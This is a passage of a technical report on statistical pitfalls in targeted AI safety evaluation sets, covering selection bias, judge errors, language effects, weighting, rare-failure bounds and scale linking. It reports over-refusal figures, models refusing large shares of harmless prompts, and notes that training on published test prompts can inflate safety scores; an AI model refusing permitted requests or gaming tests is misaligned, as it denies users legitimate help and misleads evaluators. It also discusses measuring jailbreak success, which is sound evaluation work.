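Two runs of the same model in the Beta example have a correlation of 0.5, so a model that fails 10% of the pool will fail again on 55% of the prompts selected because it failed them. A successor that tends to fail on different prompts might have a correlation of only 0.3 with the old model. If it also fails 10% of the pool, it will fail 37% of the selected prompts. The successor then looks 18 percentage points safer, even though both models fail the full pool at the same rate and both were scored on fresh responses. Any set that a developer builds from its older models' failures, as OpenAI did for Production Benchmarks, carries this risk.

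*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), for example, contains 80,000 harmless prompts that sound suspicious. Its hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard, consists of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of six large models refused. This filter practically guarantees that the six models refuse at least half of the subset on average, however rarely they refuse other prompts. Their actual average was 62%.

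| Model in the filter | Refused | Close relative outside the filter | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 2 13B | 91.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 46.9% | Qwen 1.5 32B | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | Llama 3 8B | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 12.7% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 38.4% |

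The clearest sign of bias is in the Llama 2 family. The 70B model refused slightly less often than the two smaller models on the full set of 80,000 prompts, but more often than either on the hard subset. Cui and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how they built the subset. In most other families, the order was the same on both sets. Of the six models in the table that share a family with a filter model, four refused more often than that filter model. The filter evidently also affects other models in the same family, so excluding only the filter models would not make a comparison fair.

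Later models refused far fewer prompts in the hard subset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%, less than half as many as Claude 3 Opus, and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3.0%, compared with 37.7% for Llama 3 70B. Some of this improvement is real, since Anthropic also reported less over-refusal for Claude 3.5. The hard subset can't show how much of it is real, and Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

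Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this kind of bias more directly. They used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four reading and reasoning benchmarks. The filter trains many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on benchmarks filtered with that same model, and none rose.

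The rankings of models that weren't used for filtering also changed from one filter to another. This was partly a floor effect. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With the scores bunched just above chance, a few questions could change a model's rank.

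Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models instead of one. Calibrating on a panel of models is a similar approach, and when Wang and colleagues removed any one of their nine models from the panel, that model's estimated ability hardly changed. To compare two versions of one model, an evaluator can select prompts without using any model from that family, or take half the prompts from each version's failures and collect new responses from both versions.

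### The gravest requests drop out

Models agree most about the most clearly harmful requests, so selecting prompts that models disagree on removes those requests first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports answers from 114 models to 20,986 items, mostly choices between a better and a worse response. Before fitting their curves, the researchers dropped 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. Safety items made up about a fifth of the total but 55% of those dropped, which the researchers attribute to broad agreement on clear cases.

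Prompts near the threshold are often ambiguous or dual-use, meaning that the information they ask for has both legitimate and harmful uses. Setting a quota for each type of harm helps only partly. If models refuse every explicit request for help with a weapon, the evaluator will have to fill the weapons quota with the prompts whose purpose is least clear. The set will then include prompts about weapons, but not the explicit requests that originally worried the evaluator.

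Easy prompts help to catch a model that has got worse, and the most harmful requests are the most important to keep. If a new version complied with 5% of them instead of 0.1%, a targeted set without them would not show the change. An evaluator should therefore keep them in a separate, fixed list and examine every failure. Reweighting the results can restore the original balance between subjects, but only for subjects that still have prompts after filtering.

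The mix of subjects can also change which model looks better. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88.0%, but on sexual topics Opus refused 39.2% and Gemini 87.3%. Gemini would look more over-cautious than Opus on a set with many more prompts on sexual topics.

### Wrong labels

Borderline prompts are harder for people to label, so a targeted set may contain more labelling mistakes, depending on the selection rule.

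Selecting questions that good models get wrong seems to pick up labelling mistakes. Phang and colleagues used two benchmarks in which five people had labelled each question. The labellers agreed less on the questions that remained after filtering, and agreement fell further as the filtering model got stronger. The researchers could not tell whether these questions were wrongly labelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

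Selecting prompts that models refuse can greatly increase the proportion of harmful prompts left in a test set by mistake. Cui and colleagues used three language models to remove harmful prompts from OR-Bench. They estimate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful beforehand, about 1.8% still were afterwards. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so a filter for refusals keeps a larger share of the harmful prompts. If the remaining harmful prompts were ten times as likely as the harmless ones to pass the filter, they would make up about 15% of the hard subset. The test would penalise models for correctly refusing those prompts.

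Selecting for high discrimination can have the opposite effect, as Hofmann and colleagues found when adaptive tests drawn from MMLU almost entirely avoided mislabelled questions. Land and Bikel's results help explain why. They added an upper limit, *d*, to the three-parameter model:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

Here *d* is the chance that even an extremely able model gives the answer marked as correct. For each item, the researchers compared how well the curve fitted the responses with *d* fixed at 1 and at 0. They flagged items where 0 fitted better, which meant that more able models were less likely to agree with the label.

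Of the 874 flagged items, 81% turned out to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. (GPT-5.4 made these judgements after reading other models' arguments, so they may share errors common to strong models.) The mislabelled items stood out for their low upper limits, not their difficulty. A two-parameter fit has no parameter for the upper limit, so it tends to give such an item a low discrimination or an extreme difficulty. An evaluator who ranks prompts by information will usually pass over the items with low discrimination but may select those with extreme difficulty when looking for very hard prompts.

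This check works less well for refusal tests. The method assumes that more able models answer correctly even when the label is wrong, but the most able models on a refusal test are the strictest, and they also refuse harmless requests that are wrongly labelled harmful. Such wrong labels are common enough to matter. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked GPT-5.2 to rate the 315 requests in MultiJail, a set of supposedly harmful prompts, and it rated 45 of them benign or mostly harmless. One of the 45 asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

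### Judge errors

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It can miss an unsafe response or mark a safe one as unsafe. If the true failure rate is *r*, the judge will on average record a rate of

TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of unsafe responses that it catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as unsafe.

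Suppose the judge makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time. If the true failure rate is 2%, the judge records 6.8%, and 72% of the recorded failures are false. If the true rate is 50%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the judge records 50%, and only 5% of the recorded failures are false. With constant error rates, the judge's mistakes therefore distort the results of a test near its ceiling more than those of a test near the threshold.

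The advantage could disappear if judges made many more mistakes on borderline prompts, but a borderline prompt doesn't necessarily produce responses that are hard to judge. A model may flatly refuse it half the time and fully comply the other half, and both kinds of response are easy to judge. Responses are harder to judge when they help a little, or when they sound helpful but contain nothing useful.

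*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The first set had 400 responses, including refusals, and the second had 330 with no explicit refusals, which should make them harder to judge. Precision, the share of recorded successes that are real, was much lower on the second set for most judges. It was only 64.7% for JailbreakBench's judge.

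That fall in precision is mostly due to the low share of real successes. Only 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, so even a modest false positive rate meant that many of the recorded successes were false. The published figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge caught about 75% of the real successes and wrongly flagged about 12% of the failures. On a set where half the attacks succeeded, the same error rates would give a precision of about 87%. The best judge, JADES, was more accurate on the second set (95.2% against 92.3%) and had a lower false positive rate (3.9% against 5.8%). The two sets differ in their models, attacks and labelling rules, so this is not a clean test, but it doesn't support the idea that judges do much worse when the clear refusals are gone.

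Judges can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had judges score each response ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts overstate success, but the ten-verdict rule is very strict. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would count as a success only 35% of the time. The test set also had only ten prompts. Still, the result shows that many verdicts were unstable, so an evaluator who selects prompts using single verdicts will get regression to the mean from variation in the judge's verdicts as well as in the model's responses.

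Setting the judge's temperature to zero removed the drop. This setting makes the verdicts repeatable, but not necessarily correct. Averaging several verdicts instead keeps the information about which responses are doubtful.

Differences in the judge's error rates between the two arms of a comparison are more serious, because they can create a gap where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with true failure rates of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's mistakes are mostly misses on one model and mostly false alarms on the other, it can record failure rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happened in one study, where the judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response but rarely made that mistake with other models.

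The remedy is to have people label a sample of responses from each arm, estimate TPR and FPR separately, and correct each recorded rate:

corrected rate = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, the error rates are 76% and 16% for the first model and 90% and 30% for the second. The correction gives 50% for both models.

### Differences between languages

A prompt near the threshold in English may be nowhere near it in Swahili. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which means that people of equal ability have different chances on the same item because they belong to different groups. Zhang, Patel and colleagues extended the two-parameter model to measure it:

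P = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]).

The new terms are zero in English. In any other language, δ is the change in the model's ability, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of the prompt in that language. If the prompts in a targeted set had an average τ of 0.5 in Swahili, every model would look half a logit less safe than it is in that language. With a discrimination of 1, a true pass rate of 50% would become 38%.

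The researchers ran MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages on 61 configurations of 16 models and collected ten responses to each prompt. Contrary to expectation, English was the least safe language for 22 of the configurations, including all of those for Grok and DeepSeek. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali responses.

Selection can make these differences matter more. The languages with the least training text had more prompts on which a model's ten responses were mixed, so a filter for mixed responses would keep a larger share of the Swahili and Javanese versions than of the English ones. After the researchers adjusted for each language's general difficulty, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other languages.

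An evaluator who picks prompts because they are unusually difficult in one language will also pick up many that are mistranslated or lose something because of cultural differences. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so it hardly matters for the typical prompt. But among the 50 prompts with the most extreme values, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, where two would be expected by chance. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers also examined 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations and judged that 12 had lost something because of cultural differences, such as a reference to an American institution. Judges also disagreed more often on the 100 most extreme prompts, at 17.7% compared with 9.8% for the rest.

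Evaluators can correct for language by estimating difficulty separately in each language and linking the scales with anchor prompts, which should be equally difficult in every language. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least. In simulations where the differences between languages were balanced, at most 4% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable. When half of the prompts were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% of the anchors were unsuitable, which is worse than choosing at random. The method works only if most prompts are unaffected or the effects cancel out. Native speakers should therefore read the prompts whose difficulty changes most before an evaluator relies on them.

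### Biases that random sets share

One defense of targeted sets is that random samples have biases too. A random sample inherits any flaws in its pool. A random draw from MultiJail would contain about 14% harmless requests and a proportional share of the dataset's mistranslations. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues are another flawed pool. Chouldechova and colleagues judged some of them to be harmless, and models complied with 80% to 94% of the requests in some categories, such as adult content, with no attack. When most scores are near the ceiling, false alarms by the judge also affect a random sample more than a targeted set.

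Regression to the mean arises only when an evaluator chooses prompts by their results. The bias against the models used for selection also arises this way, but a random sample will have it too if the pool consists of older models' failures. The shortage of grave requests and the differences between languages already exist in many pools, and selection usually makes them worse.

An evaluator can directly measure how selecting prompts near the threshold changes the share of wrong labels. Reviewers check the labels on a random sample from the pool and a sample from the targeted set, without knowing which prompts came from which, and the evaluator compares the error rates. If 14% of the pool is mislabelled, about 130 prompts from each would be enough to detect a doubling with 80% power.

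## Estimating failure rates in use from a targeted set

Even a targeted set with none of these biases gives the wrong failure rate for a model in use, because its mix of prompts differs from the mix that users send. Suppose 96% of a model's traffic is ordinary and fails 0.1% of the time, while the other 4% lies near the refusal threshold and fails 40% of the time. The true failure rate is

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 40% = 1.7%.

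An evaluator tests 300 near-threshold prompts and 100 ordinary ones. About 120 of the near-threshold prompts fail and probably none of the ordinary ones, so the measured failure rate is 30%, nearly 18 times the true rate.

OpenAI warns that error rates on its Production Benchmarks do not represent average traffic. It makes a rough correction for one other test, which measures gender stereotypes. The test uses over 600 prompts chosen to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so OpenAI divides the result by ten before publishing it.

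Dividing by a fixed number works only while failure rates on near-threshold and ordinary prompts change in proportion. Suppose a new version of the model in the example fails 20% of near-threshold prompts, down from 40%, and 1% of ordinary ones, up from 0.1%. The failure rate on the test halves to 15%, although the true rate rises slightly, from 1.70% to 1.76%.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

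A better correction is to record each prompt's chance of selection and weight its result by the inverse of that chance. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952. In the example, suppose the evaluator drew the 400 prompts at random, within each group, from a pool of 100,000 logged requests.

| | Near-threshold | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the pool | 4,000 | 96,000 |
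| Prompts tested | 300 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 7.5% | 0.104% |
| Weight (1 ÷ chance) | 13.3 | 960 |
| Average number of failures in the test | 120 | 0.1 |
| Estimated failures in the pool (failures × weight) | 1,600 | 96 |

The estimates add up to 1,696 failures in 100,000 requests, or 1.7%, on average over many such tests. In about 90% of tests, no ordinary prompt will fail, and the estimate will be about 1.6%. If one ordinary prompt fails, its weight of 960 raises the estimate by almost one percentage point.

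The weighted estimate is still more precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size. Its standard error is 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.65 for 400 prompts drawn at random from all traffic. A random sample would need about 1,600 prompts to match it. Using more ordinary prompts within the 400 would reduce the error further, to 0.25 points at the best split of about 157 near-threshold prompts and 243 ordinary ones.

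The correction fails for any kind of prompt that had no chance of selection, because there are no results to weight. Suppose 1% of the traffic is in a language that the evaluator left out of the pool. Those requests might never fail or always fail, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1.7% to 2.7%, and the test results could not narrow that range.

Many common selection rules create such gaps. A filter that drops every prompt on which the panel agrees may exclude the most serious requests. An adaptive test that always picks the most informative prompt gives every other prompt no chance of selection at that step. To keep the correction possible, the evaluator has to draw prompts at random, giving informative prompts a higher chance and every other prompt at least a small one.

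Weighting corrects only the mix of prompts. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks on the base model without the product's additional safeguards, so even a perfectly weighted result would not be the rate at which harmful responses reach users. The judge's errors also remain in the estimate, and a false alarm on an ordinary prompt gets the same weight of 960 as a real failure.

### Active testing

Active testing combines informative selection with this kind of correction. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict how large the tested model's error will be on each item in a pool. They then draw items one at a time, giving each a chance proportional to its predicted error. Each result gets the weight

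v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of draws, m is the number of the current draw and q is the chance that the chosen item had. If all remaining items have an equal chance, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the test, an item with ten times the equal chance gets a weight of about 0.1, and one with a tenth of it gets a weight of about 10.

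Active testing matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter as many labelled items on simpler image-recognition datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. Without the weights, the same kind of selection clearly overestimated the error. Kossen and colleagues also gave every item a minimum chance of selection, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme when the surrogate is badly wrong.

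The best prompts for estimating a failure rate differ somewhat from those with the most item information. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) describes a selection rule based on the root-mean-square error expected on each item. For a pass-or-fail score, this error is the square root of the chance of failure. A prompt that the model always fails should therefore come up about 1.4 times as often as one it fails half the time, even though it doesn't help locate the threshold. Estimating a rate requires finding out where the failures are, including the predictable ones.

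In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt, stays fixed during the test and can be much smaller than the model under test. On text-classification tasks, the method typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. It did badly in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate helped to test a model of the same size on film reviews. They traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 items on which the tested model had the largest errors, 75% were mislabelled. Removing the items with large errors solved the problem, but an evaluator who did that on a refusal test might also remove real failures.

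The weights can make the estimate unreliable when a model writes full responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that adapted versions of the earlier method did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. The surrogate sometimes gave a low chance of selection to items that were difficult for the tested model, and the large weights on those items then dominated the estimate.

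Liu and colleagues solved this by weighting groups instead of single items. A smaller model answers every question ten times, and the researchers sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers disagree. They then draw questions at random within each group, taking more from groups that are large or have uncertain outcomes. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, so a smaller model that is a poor surrogate only reduces precision. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision. The saving is much smaller than in the traffic example, where nearly all the failures come from 4% of requests. The researchers tested only questions whose answers a program can check, so the saving on refusal tests is unknown.

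### Predicting the full score from a fitted model

An evaluator can instead predict the results for prompts that the model wasn't tested on. With item response theory, the evaluator estimates the model's ability from a short test, uses the fitted curves to predict its chance of failure on every other prompt, and averages the predictions. No single result gets a very large weight, but any error in the curves carries over into the estimated failure rate.

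Predicting failure rates from a fitted model is risky when a targeted set is used to estimate failures in ordinary traffic. A prompt that a model fails 0.1% of the time is 6.9 logits below its threshold if the prompt's discrimination is 1. If the true discrimination is 0.8, the failure rate at that distance is 0.4%. Responses near the threshold would hardly reveal the mistake. Berrada and colleagues compared weighting with prediction from their fixed surrogate, and prediction did significantly worse in all but one case.

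*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's full score on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models for each benchmark. Each method used complete results for a panel of models and results on only 50 items for each model under test. The panel was a random three-quarters of the models in one version of the experiment. In the other, it was the worst-scoring half, and the models under test were the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

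| Method | Models like the panel, 50 items | Models better than the panel, 50 items | Models better than the panel, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks, item response theory only | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
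| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the new models resembled the panel, a regression on randomly chosen items reduced the error by 37% on average and beat most methods that choose their items carefully. When the new models were better than the panel, the regression's error was about three times that of a plain average, and quadrupling the number of items barely reduced it. The methods based on item response theory lost much less accuracy than regression did, but they no longer beat the plain average.

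Only the method in the last row beat the plain average in both versions. It predicts the result for every item from the panel's results, then uses its errors on the random sample to correct the total. If the predictions are useless, the estimate is about as good as the plain average. For models better than the panel, it reduced the estimation error by 12.6% with 50 items but by only 2.3% with 200.

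Zhang and colleagues conclude that doubling the random sample beats every method, even for models like those in the panel. Their averages do not quite support this, since regression with 50 items had an error of 2.9 points and a random sample of 100 had an error of 3.3. For models better than those in the panel, the conclusion holds, with an error of 3.1 points for 100 random items and 4.0 for the best method with 50.

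Prediction helps least when a new model is safer than every model in the panel, which is what its developer usually hopes for. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built short safety tests, but the models they held out were a random quarter of the same pool, so their results don't show whether this is also true for refusal. An error of three or four points, though tolerable for a capability score, would make an estimate of a 1.7% failure rate useless.

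Researchers are still improving these methods. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add corrected predictions to active testing. This can roughly halve the variance if the errors in the weighted estimate and in the predictions have a correlation of 0.7. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the size of the correction is fixed in advance. They tested the method on tabular data and images, not on language models. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) introduces a method that can learn from earlier models even when they answered different questions.

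### Rare and grave failures

An evaluator may run thousands of prompts without seeing any of the worst kinds of failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero failures in 300 prompts therefore puts the limit at about 1%, and zero in 3,000 puts it at about 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

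*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, the Clopper-Pearson interval. This interval splits the 5% equally between its two ends, so its upper limit after zero failures is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n.

These limits apply only to the kind of prompt in the sample. If one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including at least one. The evaluator should sample such requests separately. If 3,000 of them produced no failures, the failure rate on weapons requests would be below 0.1%, and such failures would occur in fewer than one in ten million requests overall. Ten responses to each of 300 requests would not be enough, because responses to the same request are not independent. The limit also holds only if the judge catches every failure. If it catches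 only 80%, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

Three newer methods are designed to study failures too rare to appear in a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful response, then uses the ten highest chances to forecast the highest in a much larger set of prompts. The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest chance by a constant.

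| Number of prompts | Highest chance of a harmful response | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | −3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | −1.33 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% | −0.89 |

In this invented example, the logarithm shrinks by a third at each step. In the researchers' own misuse tests, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution, so it can't predict an attack unlike any in the test. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful answer or keyword. This takes less compute than judging sampled responses, but the result may not match the chance that the model gives useful help.

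*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 using about 65,000 model runs. The more accurate approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common. It then weights each result by how likely the input was originally, on the same principle as weighting by the chance of selection. The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates to the extremes.

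Both approaches outperformed ordinary sampling, but only in a very simple setting. The models had one to four layers, the rare output was a single token (a word or part of one), and the researchers knew the exact distribution of the inputs, which nobody knows for real users' requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, the importance-sampling search often finds no input that produces them, so the estimate is zero. The extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

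Nazeri and colleagues instead prove a minimum failure rate for one fixed prompt. Their program explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the branches most likely to become harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true rate can't be lower than this sum. For one request to a 3-billion-parameter model, they proved that the chance of a harmful response was at least six in ten million. Random sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful response, which showed only that the chance was below 4.9%.

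The proof requires access to the model's token probabilities and is only as good as its definition of harm. That experiment counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, but a response can mention a term without giving any useful help. A minimum rate also can't show that a model is safe, because the true rate may be far higher. Evaluators still depend on large random samples for an upper limit.

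### A representative sample and a targeted set

An evaluator who needs both a failure rate and a sensitive comparison should build a representative sample for the first and a targeted set for the second, and report them separately. The representative sample should come from recent traffic, with each request's probability of selection recorded. If the evaluator can sort the traffic into likely hard and likely easy requests, drawing equal numbers from each group is a reasonable start. In the traffic example, 500 from each group would give a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need about 6,400 prompts to match it. Grave requests need their own sample, with results reported as the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate.

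The targeted set is for comparing models, attacks or defences on the same prompts. With about 250 prompts near the threshold, an evaluator can detect a shift of half a logit. The evaluator should report the difference between the two arms, with its uncertainty, and should not average it with results from the representative sample or present it as a failure rate in use.

Outside researchers seldom have access to a developer's traffic, so they usually can't estimate the overall failure rate. They can, however, publish a failure rate for each kind of request. The developer, or anyone else who knows the mix of traffic, can then weight those rates to estimate the overall one.

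Separate reports would have revealed the problem with the new version in the example. Its failure rate on near-threshold prompts fell from 40% to 20%, but its overall rate barely changed. It would fail about five of 500 ordinary prompts, while the old version would usually fail one or none.

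## Updating the prompt set as models change

A targeted prompt set loses value as models improve, even if every difficulty estimate was right. The prompts with the highest discrimination lose value fastest, because their information falls off most quickly with distance from a model's threshold. If a model's next version is two logits safer, a prompt at the old threshold with a discrimination of 2 gives 7% as much information as before.

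A prompt set's age alone is a poor guide to when it needs replacing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that summarises the results. The share was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Evaluators should therefore monitor scores rather than replace prompts on a fixed schedule.

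Published prompts can enter training data. A model trained to refuse 200 particular requests may refuse all of them while its threshold for refusing new requests hardly changes. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's rate of safe responses on published prompts with its rate on unpublished prompts of the same calibrated difficulty. About 90 prompts of each kind are enough to detect a gap between 70% and 50% safe responses with 80% power. If training on the published prompts made the model safer in general, that rate would rise on both sets.

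Changes in safety policy can make the scoring rule outdated. After OpenAI's move towards safe-completions, for example, a judge that accepts only refusals would fail some acceptable general answers. When evaluators change the scoring rule, they need to recalibrate the prompts, and the old pass mark no longer applies. If they have kept the panel's full responses, they can rescore them under the new rule without rerunning the models, some of which providers may have withdrawn.

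New prompts solve some of these problems but make scores harder to compare over time. The refreshed prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) were harder on average than the originals, and scores fell most for the more compliant models. A model's score can therefore fall between versions of a test even though the model hasn't changed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, but only because filters on their companies' APIs blocked the prompts before they reached the models.

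### Linking old and new prompts

Calibrating new prompts on new models produces a second scale with its own zero point. To link the two scales, evaluators include some old prompts, known as anchor items, in the new calibration. If the new models are safer than the old ones, the anchors look easier on the new scale.

| Anchor item | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
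| A | −0.5 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.3 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| D | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The correction estimated from items A, B and C is to add 1.2 logits to every value on the new scale. A new model with an ability of 0.3 would then have an ability of 1.5 on the old scale. Item D has become much easier than the other three, perhaps because it leaked into training data. Including it would raise the correction to about 1.5 logits and make every new model look 0.3 logits safer.

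Language tests for people deal with this problem routinely. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, calibrated four quarters of data from the Duolingo English Test separately, then linked them. Their items had discrimination parameters, so they had to stretch each scale as well as shift it:

θ_old = Aθ_new + B.

They dropped the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, estimated the link again, and repeated this up to five times. The linked results correlated at 0.998 for difficulty and 0.991 for discrimination (on a logarithmic scale) with those from a single calibration of all the data. Jewsbury and colleagues point out that individual anchors may change a little, as long as the anchors as a group do not.

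This condition fails if most of the anchors have leaked into training data. If training made every anchor one logit easier for new models, the anchors would still give consistent results, but all the new models would look one logit safer than they are. So at least some anchors should stay private.

A statistical test can help find individual anchors that have changed. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, then tests every other item for a shift in difficulty. It limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged items to 5%. The study compares languages, but evaluators could use the same procedure to compare older and newer models.

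Even good anchors leave some uncertainty in the link. If their differences vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, a link based on 25 anchors has a standard error of 0.1 logits. This error affects all the new models equally, so testing them on more new prompts doesn't reduce it. If each set is linked only to the one before, the errors build up, and the standard error reaches about 0.32 logits after ten independent links.

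### Keeping old difficulties fixed

An evaluator can instead avoid creating a second scale. In fixed-parameter calibration, the anchors keep their original difficulties and discriminations, and the evaluator estimates only those of the new items. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, applied this to capability benchmarks:

1. Fit curves to the first benchmark, using responses from a set of reference models.
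2. Group questions with similar parameters and keep the most typical one from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new benchmark arrives, fit its questions while holding the existing anchors' parameters fixed.
4. Choose anchors from the new benchmark and fix their parameters too.
5. Test each new model on the anchors alone, and predict its scores on all the full benchmarks.

They tried this on six benchmarks with results from 395 models, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 428 models. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not grow as they added benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and full scores for the six benchmarks.

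| Method | 25 anchors | 100 anchors | 200 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Refitting everything each time | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Keeping old parameters fixed | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Fixing the old parameters worked almost as well as refitting everything, and the cost of adding a benchmark stayed constant instead of growing.

Choosing the questions with the highest discrimination as anchors gave much larger errors, because those questions covered only a narrow part of the scale. Anchors that vary in difficulty should also last longer, since some will still be hard when models improve. On the six benchmarks, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable with about 100.

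Habba and colleagues added the benchmarks in random order, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when each new group of models is stronger than the last. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) warns that methods for estimating capability can fail when new models work in a fundamentally different way.

### Extending the scale to safer models

Anchors can place a new model accurately only if some of them lie near its threshold. In Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, Wang and colleagues extend the scale when a model's estimated ability stays more than half a logit outside the range of their nine-model panel. A search then looks for prompts to which the new model responds safely about half the time. It gives each candidate a reward of

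1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the share of safe responses. The reward is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.6 when p is 0.3 or 0.7, and 0 when the model always responds the same way.

The search stops at about 50 suitable prompts. Each panel model then responds to every one of these prompts 40 times, because the new model's responses can't show how difficult they are for other models. The researchers hold the panel's abilities fixed and use these 18,000 responses to estimate the new prompts' difficulties. They then re-estimate the new model's ability using the old and new prompts.

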